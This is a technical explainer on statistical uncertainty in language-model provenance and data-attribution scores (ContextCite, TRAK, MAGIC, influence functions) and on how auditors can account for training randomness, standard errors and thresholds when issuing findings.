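# Statistical uncertainty in provenance scores and how to set thresholds for audit findings

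## What a provenance score measures and what an audit needs from it

A language model's answer can draw on text in its prompt, text from its training data, or both. A provenance score measures how much the answer depends on one specified source, such as a document in the prompt or a set of training examples. Researchers use these scores to find mislabelled or poisoned data, to explain odd outputs, and to check whether an answer is based on the material a user supplied.

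An auditor could put provenance scores to a stricter use, such as checking a developer's promise that a withdrawn data set no longer shapes a model's answers, or a hospital's requirement that its assistant work from the patient's record rather than from general medical knowledge. The scores are estimates, though, and they change when someone retrains the model, deletes different passages or computes them another way. An auditor has to know what a score measures before debating how much it varies.

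### Output with the source, minus output without it

Provenance scoring for training data is called data attribution. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) describes a data attribution method as a function that takes a training set and an output of interest and returns one score for each training example. The usual reference for a score is how the output changes when the model is retrained without that example. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) points out that measuring this directly takes one retraining per example, which is why most methods approximate it.

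The same idea takes much less compute when applied to prompts. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) treats any subset of the prompt's tokens as a possible source, such as a document, paragraph, sentence or word. An ablation removes one or more sources to see what changes, which in this case means deleting their tokens. The model is left unchanged and runs a second time.

Both kinds of score fit one formula:

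$$r(X) = \mathbb{E}[f(\text{with } X)] - \mathbb{E}[f(\text{without } X)]$$

Here $f$ is the measured output, and the expectation averages over whatever is random in producing it. When $X$ is a whole source, $r(X)$ is the model's reliance on that source, and a number that some method returns for it is a reliance estimate. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, used this form for image classifiers. They took the probability that a model trained on the full set labels a test image correctly, and subtracted the same probability for a model trained without one particular training image. If the test image and the training image are the same, the difference is their measure of memorisation. (Signs vary between papers. Some authors subtract the other way round, so that a source which supports the answer gets a negative number.)

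Many scores replace the probability $p$ with its log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, using the natural logarithm. Cohen-Wang and colleagues do so because probabilities stop at 0 and 1 while log-odds have no such ends, which makes them an easier target for regression. Take a model that gives a certain answer with probability 0.90 when a document is in the prompt and 0.60 when the auditor deletes it:

$$\log\frac{0.90}{0.10} - \log\frac{0.60}{0.40} \approx 2.20 - 0.41 = 1.79$$

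The document multiplies the odds of the answer by six, from 3:2 to 9:1, which raises the log-odds by 1.79, the natural logarithm of six. A fall in probability from 0.99 to about 0.94 also changes the log-odds by 1.79, though it is a change of less than five percentage points. Both changes exceed a limit of one log-odds unit, but only the first exceeds a limit of 20 percentage points, so an audit standard has to specify which unit it uses.

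This difference measures whether a passage caused the response, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues call contributive attribution, rather than whether the passage supports it, which they call corroborative attribution. In their example, a model misreads a passage and states something false. The passage gets a high contributive score because it caused the statement, although nothing in it supports the statement. A passage can also support an answer without causing it, if the model would have given that answer anyway. *ContextCite* measures the probability of the original response word for word. If the model would state the same fact in other words without the document, that probability still drops, so some of the apparent reliance on the document is only for phrasing.

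### Why a number and not a label

In the worked example, the model would have given the answer more than half the time without the document. Neither "retrieved from the prompt", "memorised in training" nor "inferred" describes this answer well, which is the main reason to prefer graded scores.

Provenance labels work in a controlled setting. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) uses prompts that contradict what a model has stored, such as a statement that Paris is the capital of Italy. If the model completes the sentence with "Italy", the experimenters label the answer context knowledge. If it says "France", they label it parametric knowledge, which is held in the model's weights. They label any other answer "not defined". They can sort answers this way because they made the two sources disagree. When the prompt and training point to the same answer, they cannot tell from the output alone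 which one produced it.

Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025), in *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement*, criticise earlier work for modelling the prompt and stored knowledge as a binary choice. They add cases where the two sources support each other, and complementary cases where neither is enough alone but together they yield the answer. Instead of a single label, they give each step of a generated explanation two shares, one for the prompt and one for stored knowledge, which sum to one. Across three open-weight models, they found that both sources contribute as the explanation is generated, with a slight lean towards stored knowledge. However, they calculate these shares by projecting the model's internal state onto two learned directions, not by removing a source and measuring the difference, so a share of one half does not show how much the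 answer would change without the document.

Even memorisation is a matter of degree. Feldman and Zhang measured it on a scale where 1 means that the model gets an example's label right only if it trained on that example. They estimated a score of at least 0.3 for about 32% of the training examples in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. There is a separate dispute about whether setting a threshold on such a scale restores distinct categories of memorised and unmemorised examples.

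Scores can also mislead when an output depends on several sources. Suppose two documents in the prompt state the same fact. Deleting either one leaves the probability at 0.90, so each gets a score of zero, but deleting both lowers it to 0.60. Adding the separate scores therefore gives zero when the true reliance is 1.79. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) formally states that individual scores do not retain all joint effects and that different patterns of dependence can produce the same individual scores. For an audit, $X$ should therefore cover everything that carries the material in question, including copies, and the auditor should remove it all at once.

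### Estimand, estimate and finding

The US Food and Drug Administration's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021) distinguishes the estimand (what a trial is to estimate) from the estimator (the method) and the estimate (the numerical result). Under the guidance, sponsors should define the estimand before the trial begins, because the design depends on it. An audit needs the same three terms and a fourth, the finding, for the decision the auditor issues based on the estimate.

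The specification determines the estimand. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) divide the specification into the behaviour being measured, the intervention on the data, and the counterfactual process that turns the intervention into a new model. They argue that two attribution methods may disagree because they estimate different quantities, in which case neither need be inaccurate. In their experiments, changing the specification was enough to reorder scores that they had computed exactly.

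An auditor can remove a document from a prompt by deleting it or by replacing it with irrelevant filler of the same length, and the two methods may give different results. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) describes a suppression effect in which the mere presence of context, relevant or not, makes a model less likely to use what it has stored. It cites work in which six language models disregarded their trained answer in over 60% of such cases. Suppose the probability of the answer falls from 0.90 to 0.60 when the document is deleted, but to 0.30 when it is replaced with filler. Reliance is then 1.79 under the deletion rule and about 3.04 under the replacement rule. If the standard allows up to 2, the outcome depends on which rule the auditor uses, even with no measurement error.

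Removing a source from training data raises the question of what else should change. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) studies learners whose behaviour affects the data they see next. Removing one early event may therefore change the later data. The paper counts that change as part of the effect to be estimated, whereas an analysis of a fixed log would leave it out.

Even with the specification settled, the estimand for training data cannot be measured directly, because training is partly random. A random seed is the number that fixes the chance choices in a training run, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Retraining means running the whole training procedure again, either on the same data with a new seed or on data without the source. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, treat each run as one draw from a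 distribution of possible models. The formula above compares only the averages of two such distributions, so it can miss other differences between them. In a small regression experiment, they found a training example whose removal barely changed the average prediction but sharply increased the spread between runs.

Averaging over training runs takes a lot of compute. Feldman and Zhang estimate that measuring one example's score to a standard deviation of $\sigma$ takes on the order of $1/\sigma^2$ runs, so a data set of 50,000 examples would need millions of runs to get $\sigma$ below 0.1. They instead trained on random subsets containing 70% of the data, so that each run included some examples, excluded others, and contributed to every score. With this method, 4,000 runs were enough for CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images, and they settled for 2,000 for ImageNet. The method changes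 the quantity being estimated from influence within the full data set to influence within a random 70% of it, which they describe as closely related. An audit of one source named in advance needs far fewer runs because it estimates only one score. About a hundred runs with the source and a hundred without would give similar precision, which is quite feasible for a small classifier. For large language models, as Li and colleagues note, references based on retraining often require a prohibitive amount of compute, so the auditor has to work from an approximation.

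The standard error of an estimate is how much it would typically vary if someone repeated the whole procedure with fresh seeds and fresh ablations. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that would cover the estimand in about 95 of 100 such repetitions.

The same estimate can lead to different findings depending on its standard error. If the limit is 1.0 and the estimate is 1.79, a standard error of 0.2 gives an ordinary 95% interval of 1.40 to 2.18, which is strong evidence that reliance exceeds the limit. With a standard error of 0.6, the interval runs from 0.61 to 2.97, and an auditor who reports a breach is partly guessing because the interval includes the limit.

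### The audit question and the places where error enters

An auditor therefore asks whether this behaviour relies on source $X$ by more than a limit $L$. The specification defines the behaviour, the source and the meaning of "rely", and the audit standard sets $L$. The limit may be a ceiling, as with the withdrawn data set, where exceeding it counts against the developer, or a floor, as with the patient record, where the hospital wants the reliance to exceed it.

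Comparing a score with the limit $L$ requires the score to have the right magnitude in the right unit, which research usually doesn't require. Park and colleagues judge attribution methods by the linear datamodeling score. For each of many random subsets of the training data, they add up the scores of the examples in the subset and train a model on it, then compute the rank correlation between these sums and the models' actual outputs. Ranks are enough for someone who wants to know which examples to inspect first. But if a method inflated every score tenfold, the rank correlation would not change, while a reliance of 0.4 would become 4 and exceed almost any limit.

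Error can get into the answer at four places:

- Training. Two runs on identical data with different seeds give different models, and *f-INE* (2025) notes that influence scores inherit this randomness.
- The attribution method. Methods that avoid retraining have chance elements of their own, such as the random projections in TRAK. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, model this noise separately from the noise of retraining.
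- The surrogate. Some methods fit a simple model, usually a linear one, to predict the output from which sources are present. Its predictions can differ from what the real model does under ablation.
- The choice of specification. The procedure may estimate something other than the quantity the audit standard is about. More runs do not help here, since they only narrow the interval around the answer to a different question.

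## How training randomness makes influence vary from run to run

When an auditor compares a model trained with a source to one trained without it, part of the gap is the ordinary difference between any two training runs. The size of that ordinary difference depends on what varied between the runs and how strongly training amplified the variation.

### Where the differences come from

*Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) lists random choices in training, including the initial weights, the order in which examples arrive in small batches, and the alterations that developers often make to training images to add variety to the data set. Random number generators make all these choices, so a developer who records the seeds can repeat them.

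Hardware adds variation that no seed controls. Computers round after each addition, so a sum can depend on the order of its terms. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, because the 1 disappears in rounding, but subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1. A graphics processor (GPU) splits such sums across thousands of threads, which may finish in a different order each time. The effect on one operation was only about 0.003% of the output in one test in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*. With cuDNN, the software library used in that test, developers can turn this variation off and lose about 15% in speed, but that only works within one type of GPU. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) explains that cache sizes and memory delays differ between GPU types and change the order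 of operations, so two models can reach similar accuracy and still make very different predictions.

Differences this small matter because training can amplify them. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) reports an early "chaotic" phase in which extremely small perturbations reliably make otherwise identical runs diverge. The effect fades quickly as training goes on. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) reports that training a small graph network 1,000 times, for ten epochs each and without random initialisation, produced 1,000 different sets of weights. Models with different weights can still give the same answers, though, and an auditor cares about the spread in answers.

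Two experiments disagree about how much of that spread comes from hardware. Morin and Willetts (2020), in *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, trained image classifiers and found a standard deviation in test accuracy of 0.02 with fixed seeds and 0.027 with different seeds. They conclude that GPU effects dominate, at nearly 74% of the standard deviation. However, the variances of independent sources add, while their standard deviations do not, and the GPU share of the variance is about 55%. *The FID Lottery* (2026) fixed every seed across 24 training runs of an image generator, leaving only hardware effects, and concluded that these did not drive the spread.

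They also varied one random choice at a time and recorded the standard deviation of a common image-quality score. It was 0.336 when only the noise added during training varied, 0.294 when only the initial weights did, 0.221 when only the data order did, and 0.438 when all three varied together. If the three effects were independent, the combined figure would be about 0.50, so they overlap, and fixing one of them removes less variation than its figure suggests. Since the hardware results differ so much between setups, an auditor who plans to rely on a fixed seed should first run the same seed twice and compare the outputs.

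### Leave-one-out influence as a random variable

Leave-one-out influence is the change in a model's loss on some test example when the developer retrains without one training example. (Loss is the error that training minimises, so a helpful training example has positive influence.) With $a$ for the loss without the example and $b$ for the loss with it, the influence is $\tau = a - b$. Both terms depend on the run, and the variance of a single measurement is

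$$\mathrm{Var}(\tau) = \mathrm{Var}(a) + \mathrm{Var}(b) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(a, b)$$

With unrelated seeds, the covariance is zero and the measurement's variance includes the seed variance twice. Using the same seed on both sides can make the covariance positive, because a run that starts badly may do badly either way. Vary and colleagues also note that outputs measured on the same training run have correlated noise, so five suspicious behaviours in one retrained model are not five independent pieces of evidence.

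Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) give an early measurement of this noise in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*. They used data sets small enough to retrain leaving out each image in turn: 150 handwritten digits from three classes of MNIST, and 500 images from CIFAR-10. They trained a two-layer convolutional network ten times with each image and ten times without it, and kept the last five checkpoints of each run, which gave $T = 50$ models on each side of every comparison. In one version the initial weights varied, and in the other all runs started from the same weights and only the batch order varied.

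Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the average influence differed from zero for each pair of a training image and a test image. A small p-value means that an average this large would be unusual if the true influence were zero. With varying initial weights, the mean p-value over all pairs was 0.331 on MNIST and 0.692 on CIFAR-10. With only batch order varying, it was 0.025 on MNIST and 0.487 on CIFAR-10. (The appendix gives 0.623 for what it labels as the same CIFAR-10 experiment.) They conclude that initialisation is the greater source of noise, that noise often hides the influence of a single image, and that people should trust attribution only for the minority of pairs where influence is stable across runs.

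However, their test understates the standard error. The formula takes the variance of all $T^2 = 2{,}500$ differences between a model trained without the image and a model trained with it, then divides by $T^2$, as though the differences were independent. But they come from only 100 checkpoints, each of which is used in 50 differences. If the checkpoints were independent, the correct divisor would be $T$, so the formula makes the standard error about seven times too small. Checkpoints from the last five epochs of one run are also likely to resemble each other. If the five were identical in every run, there would be only ten independent observations with the image and ten without, and the standard error would be about sixteen times too small.

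For example, suppose the loss has a standard deviation of 0.10 between runs on each side, and the average influence is 0.02. The published formula gives a standard error of 0.0028 and a t-statistic of about 7, which would be strong evidence of influence. Counting ten independent runs per side instead gives a standard error of 0.045 and a t-statistic of 0.45, too small to distinguish the influence from zero.

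An error in this direction should make the p-values too small, yet several are too large. A well-calibrated test gives p-values that average 0.5 when the true influence is zero, and real influence only lowers them. But the CIFAR-10 average is 0.692, and the same network averaged 0.761 on a sample of pairs from the full MNIST set of 60,000 images. The most likely explanation is that Nguyen and colleagues paired their runs, training each set of initial weights both with and without the image. Much of the seed variance therefore cancels in the average difference, but their variance formula mixes every run with every other and so still includes it. For this to outweigh the sevenfold error, the losses with and without the image would need a correlation above 0.98, which is plausible when the only change is one image out of 60,000. Alternatively, the code may not have followed the printed formula.

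Either way, the p-values are not calibrated, so they are unsuitable for estimating how many pairs have detectable influence. They also depend on the number of runs, since even a tiny real influence becomes significant with enough of them. The paper also reports that the standard deviation of influence is often larger than its average absolute size, a finding that does not depend on the divisor. This supports the narrower conclusion that removing one image often changes a small network less than changing the seed does. The networks also generalized rather poorly on CIFAR-10, with nearly perfect training accuracy but only about 38% test accuracy.

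The evidence on model size is weaker than the main text suggests. There, adding a third layer raises the mean p-value on MNIST from 0.025 to 0.370 when only batch order varies. But the appendix lists the three-layer run under varying initialisation, and the two-layer figure for that condition is 0.331. If the appendix is right, the third layer made little difference. However, a vision transformer, a different type of image network, gave a much higher value of 0.786 with only batch order varying. It started from pretrained weights, so sharing a starting point does not guarantee stable influence.

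An audit usually concerns a source with many examples. Their joint effect will often be much larger than that of one image, while the seed variance stays about the same, so the noise-to-signal ratio should be lower than in these experiments.

Stable scores can also be inaccurate. One fast approximation in the study scores a pair of images by the angle between their loss gradients. Its mean p-value on MNIST was 0.003, compared with 0.331 for actual retraining, and Nguyen and colleagues call it overconfident. In the setting they examine most closely, the approximations' average scores did not correlate with average leave-one-out influence. A developer who shows that a score barely changes between seeds has shown that the method is repeatable, but not that it measures reliance.

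### Attribution to a distribution of models

Nguyen and colleagues treat randomness mainly as a reason for distrust. Mlodozeniec and colleagues make it part of what attribution should predict, and they give three ways to compare the distributions of outputs with and without the source:

- Mean influence is the difference in averages from the reliance formula.
- Variance influence is how much the variance between runs rises when the source is gone.
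- Wasserstein influence is the smallest root-mean-square distance by which one would have to move the outputs of one distribution to turn it into the other.

(*f-INE* uses a fourth measure, which is how easily one can tell the two distributions apart.)

Suppose the log-odds of a correct answer follow a normal distribution with mean 2.0 both with and without the source, but the standard deviation is 0.3 with it and 0.9 without it. Mean influence is zero, variance influence is $0.81 - 0.09 = 0.72$, and Wasserstein influence is 0.6. Almost no runs with the source have log-odds below 1 (a probability of 0.73), compared with about 13% of runs without it. Auditors using a standard based on means would report no reliance on this source, even though it makes the answer dependable.

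Wasserstein influence detects this case but is awkward to compare with a limit. It can't be negative, so any finite sample of runs gives a positive value even when the source has no effect. An auditor would need to compare two groups of runs on identical data to learn how large that value typically is.

All three measures need samples from the distribution without the source, and retraining is the expensive way to get them. Unrolled differentiation approximates them from ordinary training runs. It tracks a response $r_t$, the rate at which the weights at step $t$ would change as the developer gradually turns down one example:

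$$r_{t+1} = (I - \eta_t H_t)\, r_t + \eta_t g_t$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, $\eta_t$ is the step size, $H_t$ is the curvature of the loss on the current batch, and $g_t$ is the example's contribution to the batch gradient, which is zero when the example is absent. The response starts at zero. Each appearance of the example adds a term, and the curvature at later steps shrinks or enlarges it. Adding the final response to the final weights estimates where the same run would have ended without the example. Repeating this over many seeds gives two sets of models, one trained with the example and one estimated without it, from which to calculate any of the three measures.

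Influence functions are an older method that takes less compute and uses only the end of training. Researchers have applied them to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The usual derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum, which isn't true of neural networks. Mlodozeniec and colleagues link influence functions to the response $r$ without this assumption. At a minimum of the loss, the pushes and the curvature balance on average, so $Hr = \bar{g}$, where $H$ is the curvature of the full loss and $\bar{g}$ is the example's share of the full gradient. Solving for $r$ gives the influence function, $H^{-1}\bar{g}$. They prove that the response converges to this value, plus a possible component in directions where the loss is flat.

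The theorem has several conditions:

- The loss must be smooth, with bounded curvature, and the weights and responses must stay bounded.
- The step sizes must shrink towards zero, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite.
- Training must approach a local minimum and not a saddle point.
- The example's gradient must have no component in the flat directions, and curvature in the other directions must stay clear of zero.
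- Near the minima, idealised training paths must converge uniformly and have finite length. The authors consider this the most meaningful technical assumption.

These conditions are much milder than requiring a single minimum, but they assume plain stochastic gradient descent that runs for long enough. Developers usually train language models with other optimisers and often stop well before a minimum, so the theorem does not directly cover those models. Influence functions also leave out the flat component, which depends on the history of the run.

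Training randomness matters to an audit mainly because an influence function computed on one trained model gives one draw from a distribution of possible scores. Anyone who reports that score as the influence of a source is relying on a single training run.

The experiments support the approach, though some of the tests are easy. On a small regression task about concrete, Mlodozeniec and colleagues removed part of the data and compared the original and predicted models with models they actually retrained. The predicted models were closer to the retrained ones than the originals were, both in mean and in Wasserstein distance, but this only shows that the method is better than assuming nothing changes. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also report that distributional influence is better than fixed-seed influence for choosing which examples to drop when training vision transformers.

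Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that influence functions seemed to fail at leave-one-out prediction because earlier work used too few samples, and that they can make these predictions when treated as a distributional method. This fits the poor correlations in the 2023 data from Nguyen and colleagues. Ten runs per side left their reference noisy, which lowers the correlation of even a perfect method. This doesn't prove that more runs would have raised the correlations enough for those particular approximations to succeed. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* cites work suggesting that practical influence calculations can track a different quantity from leave-one-out retraining, which could also explain the poor correlations.

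### The deployed model or the average over retrainings

A company deploys one model, and a person affected by its answer may have little interest in what other seeds would have produced. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, make this case for attributing a single model. They split the squared error of any prediction about a retrained model into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{f} - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat{f} - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(f)$$

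Here $f$ is the output of the retrained model and $\hat{f}$ is the prediction made from the data. A better attribution method can reduce the first part, but the second is seed variance, which no method can predict from the data. If the auditor fixes the initial weights, the batch order and every other random choice, this variance becomes zero. The auditor is then asking how this particular run would have ended with different data.

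MAGIC answers it by differentiating through the whole training run. It starts from the gradient of the output with respect to the final weights and works backwards one training step at a time. At each step it adds up how much the output would change if each example in the batch counted slightly more or less. The result is one number $m_i$ per training example, and the estimated reliance on a source $X$ is their sum:

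$$\hat{r}(X) = \sum_{i \in X} m_i$$

As *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) points out, one such calculation gives predictions for every possible subset of the data. It covers only one output, and each further output needs another calculation that takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. On CIFAR-10, the calculation for a single output took about 15 minutes on one GPU, and Ilyas and Engstrom say TRAK is 20 to 100 times slower.

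To test the method, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets of the training data, retrained with everything else fixed, and compared predicted with actual losses. The rank correlation was 0.96 for an image classifier on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. It was 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned on instructions, while existing methods did no better than guessing. The predictions also had roughly the right magnitude, which an audit requires, while TRAK's predictions were not of the right order of magnitude.

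The comparison is somewhat unfair to TRAK, which aims to predict average behaviour across training runs. The reference was a single seed, so effects specific to that seed counted as errors. The test also used random subsets, whereas an audit removes a particular source, and adding up separate scores can miss overlap between that source's examples. MAGIC's accuracy already declines when the random subsets grow to 20% of the data, because a linear approximation gets worse further from the original data set.

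Mlodozeniec and colleagues object that fixing the seed may not keep the runs with and without an example close. Training can be chaotic, so a small change in the data can lead to a different region of weight space. Deleting an example also moves every later one up a place in the training order, so each later batch loses one example and gains another.

Ilyas and Engstrom solve the batch problem simply, by leaving a removed example in place with a weight of zero so that the other examples stay in their original batches. The audit specification should therefore describe the counterfactual as a run with gaps in it. Chaos is harder to deal with. MAGIC only works when training is smooth, meaning that a small change in an example's weight changes the gradient only a little, and Ilyas and Engstrom acknowledge that many standard training routines are not smooth. They work around this by training for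 a few hundred steps and treating the result as the starting point. This fits Kwok and colleagues' finding that sensitivity is greatest early in training, but the attribution then leaves out any influence the source had during those first steps.

*MathaMAGICal* (2026) shows how much the length of the run matters. On a model with 86 million parameters, the MAGIC calculation for the full run overflowed because its numbers grew too large for the computer to represent. With capped gradients, the linear datamodeling score was only 0.17 to 0.22. When the experimenters started from intermediate checkpoints of a model with 152 million parameters and attributed just 100 steps, the score was 0.86 to 0.99.

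If each training step enlarges a perturbation by 1%, the perturbation grows less than threefold in 100 steps but by a factor of about $10^{43}$ in 10,000 steps, which is beyond the range of 32-bit floating-point numbers. The evidence for fixed-seed attribution is therefore good for fine-tuning and short stretches of training, but weak for a language model trained from scratch.

An audit should not compare the deployed model with the average of several models retrained without the source, because the difference includes variation from the deployed model's random seed. Suppose the deployed model has log-odds of 2.2 for the answer, models retrained with the source average 1.6, and models retrained without it average 0.4. Comparing the deployed model with the 0.4 average gives a reliance of 1.8, which breaches a limit of 1.5, although the difference between the two averages is only 1.2. The extra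 0.6 is the gap between the deployed model and the average of its own training procedure, and it would be there even if the source had no effect.

The choice between averaging over retrainings and fixed-seed attribution depends on the claim under audit. If a developer promises that its training procedure doesn't depend on a withdrawn data set, or plans to retrain regularly, the relevant quantities are the average effect and its spread across retrainings. If the claim is about why the deployed model gave a particular answer, fixed-seed attribution fits better. Where fixed-seed attribution works, it can serve both purposes, since Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging accurate single-model predictions over several seeds gives the average effect. The average alone can't serve both, because it doesn't determine the effect in any one run.

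For fixed-seed attribution, the auditor must also be able to reproduce the deployed model, which requires the initial weights, the batch order, the training code and usually the same type of GPU. If the developer did not keep these records, the auditor can measure only the average over retrainings.

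## Where TRAK scores get their noise and what averaging removes

TRAK approximates the average effect of a training example over many possible training runs, without retraining for each example. It still needs several trained models, because a score computed from one model is very noisy. Averaging over models reduces that noise, but some of TRAK's errors are similar in every model, so averaging doesn't remove them.

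### From trained models to a score

TRAK starts from a problem that statisticians can already solve. Logistic regression predicts the log-odds of a label as a weighted sum of inputs, and a standard formula approximates how a prediction changes when someone leaves out one training example. Park and colleagues apply this formula to neural networks by treating the output as a linear function of the weights near their final values. The inputs for each example are then its gradient, which lists how fast the output would change with each weight. The procedure has five steps:

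1. Train $M$ models, each with a new seed and on its own random subset of the data, often half of it. The seed and the choice of subset both add noise. More models reduce it, but a larger projection (step 3) does not.
2. For each model, compute the gradient of the log-odds of the correct label, for every training example and for the output under study. This adds no chance element. It does add approximation error, since the network isn't really linear, and neither more models nor a larger projection removes that.
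3. Shorten each gradient to $k$ numbers by multiplying it by a matrix of random draws. Different draws give different scores. A larger $k$ reduces this noise, and so do more models, because each gets a fresh matrix.
4. Compute a kernel term and a weight for each training example. This is fixed arithmetic with no randomness, but it leaves out parts of the regression formula, which neither more models nor a larger projection puts back.
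5. Average over the models and, for some data sets, set small scores to zero. The cutoff comes from tuning on trained models, so it can change with the ensemble.

For a single model, the score of training example $i$ is the product of the two terms in step 4:

$$\tau_i = a_i\, q_i, \qquad a_i = \phi(z)^\top (\Phi^\top \Phi)^{-1} \phi_i, \qquad q_i = 1 - p_i$$

$\phi_i$ is the shortened gradient of the training example, $\phi(z)$ is that of the output under study, and $\Phi$ stacks the shortened gradients of all training examples. The kernel term $a_i$ is large when the two gradients point the same way, and the inverse matrix discounts directions that many training examples share. The weight $q_i$ is the probability that the model gives to wrong labels for example $i$. An example that the model already predicts with near certainty barely changes the model's parameters, so it gets a low score.

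Training on random halves also changes the estimand to influence within data sets half the size of the real one, much as Feldman and Zhang's method estimates influence within a random 70% of the data. An example has fewer substitutes in a smaller data set, so its influence there may well be larger. Training more models makes the estimate of half-size influence more precise but does not reduce the gap between half-size and full-size influence.

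### The standard error of a product of averages

It would be natural to compute $\tau_i$ for each model and take the mean. Park and colleagues instead average the two terms separately and then multiply:

$$\hat\tau_i = \bar q_i\, \bar a_i, \qquad \bar q_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} q_{m,i}, \qquad \bar a_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} a_{m,i}$$

TRAK averages the factors of its score separately across models, mainly for numerical stability, but this also improved the ranking. On CIFAR-2, which contains only the cats and dogs from CIFAR-10, the linear datamodeling score (LDS) was 0.499 with separate averages and 0.416 with the mean of the models' scores.

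The two results differ by the covariance of $q$ and $a$ across the models, as Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, point out:

$$\hat\tau_i = \overline{(qa)}_i - \mathrm{Cov}_M(q_i, a_i)$$

Here $\overline{(qa)}_i$ is the mean of the models' own scores. With more models, the covariance converges to a value that is generally not zero. Tong and colleagues call this a persistent bias, although the mean of the models' own scores isn't the true influence either.

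The usual formula for a standard error, the standard deviation of the models' scores divided by $\sqrt{M}$, therefore belongs to a number that TRAK does not report. A jackknife avoids this problem. The auditor leaves out one model at a time, recomputes the whole score from the others, and measures how much the results differ:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{M-1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\big(\hat\tau_{(-m)} - \bar\tau_{(\cdot)}\big)^2}$$

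Here $\hat\tau_{(-m)}$ is the score without model $m$, and $\bar\tau_{(\cdot)}$ is the mean of these $M$ scores. The table uses invented numbers for one training example and four models.

| Model | Weight $q$ | Kernel term $a$ | Own score $qa$ | TRAK score without this model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 3.8 | 0.38 | 0.489 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 2.2 | 0.44 | 0.622 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.604 |
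| 4 | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.544 |

The mean of the four models' own scores is 0.405, with a standard error of 0.013 by the usual formula. But TRAK's score is $0.30 \times 1.95 = 0.585$, and its jackknife standard error is 0.091, seven times larger. If the limit were 0.5, the first calculation would seem to show clearly that influence is below it. The second puts the score above the limit by less than one standard error, which is too little to show whether influence is above or below it.

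The jackknife can also estimate how the score would change with more models. The four leave-one-out scores average 0.565, which is 0.020 below the full score. Multiplying this gap by $M - 1 = 3$ gives an estimated small-ensemble bias of $-0.06$, so with many more models the score would approach about 0.645, further from 0.405 than it is now.

None of this requires more training, because the auditor only has to keep each model's $q$ and $a$. The auditor can also use a bootstrap, repeatedly drawing $M$ models from the ensemble with replacement, recomputing the score each time, and taking the standard deviation of the results. With four models, the bootstrap standard error for a simple average is about 13% too small. In both cases the unit to leave out or redraw is an independently trained model.

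The standard error is itself uncertain when there are few models. If scores are roughly normal, its relative error is about $1/\sqrt{2(M-1)}$, which is 41% for four models, 24% for ten and 7% for a hundred. A 95% interval from four models also needs a multiplier of about 3.2 instead of 1.96, so the interval in the invented example is roughly 0.30 to 0.87.

Setting small scores to zero can hide their noise. If a score falls below the cutoff in every leave-one-out calculation, the jackknife gives a standard error of exactly zero. The cutoff can also hide reliance on a large source. If 5,000 examples each contribute 0.0004, the total reliance is 2.0, but any cutoff above 0.0004 reduces it to zero. Park and colleagues found the cutoff useful on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but not on their two binary classification tasks. An auditor measuring reliance on a whole source should not apply the cutoff.

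Park and colleagues computed the 95% bootstrap intervals in the TRAK paper for the LDS, by resampling the data subsets in the test. The intervals therefore show how precisely the test measured the method's average performance, not how much any one score might change with a new ensemble.

### Ensemble size and cheaper members

The original 2023 experiments show how noisy TRAK scores from a single model are. On CIFAR-2, the LDS rose from 0.096 with one model to 0.203 with five and 0.516 with a hundred. Even the single-model version did better than the earlier gradient-based methods in the comparison.

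As $k$ grew, the LDS first rose, because larger projections preserve the gradients better, and then fell. Park and colleagues suggest that a smaller projection also acts as regularisation, stopping the regression from fitting quirks of one model's gradients. The best $k$ was higher for larger ensembles, which fits this explanation, since averaging also removes some of those quirks. The largest projection an auditor can compute is therefore not always the best, particularly with few models.

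Large-scale uses of TRAK usually average over only a few models, because TRAK has to compute a gradient for every training example under every model. Park and colleagues used a hundred models for CLIP, which matches images to captions, but only ten for a language model with 300 million parameters. If everything else were equal, the standard error with ten models would be about three times that with a hundred. Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024), in *DSDM*, used the TRAK estimator to choose training text from about 217 million passages. Models trained on their selections matched models trained on random text with twice the compute. But choosing data only requires a useful ranking, and an error in one passage's score hardly matters when the selection contains millions, whereas an error in the score of a single audited source can change the finding.

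Engstrom and colleagues also averaged each passage's score over many sample questions from the target task. This removes question-specific noise but not noise from the models, because the same models produce the scores for every question.

One way to get more ensemble members without training more models is to use checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. With a hundred checkpoints on CIFAR-10, Park and colleagues got an LDS of 0.355 when every checkpoint came from a different run, 0.350 when they came from ten runs and 0.329 when they came from five.

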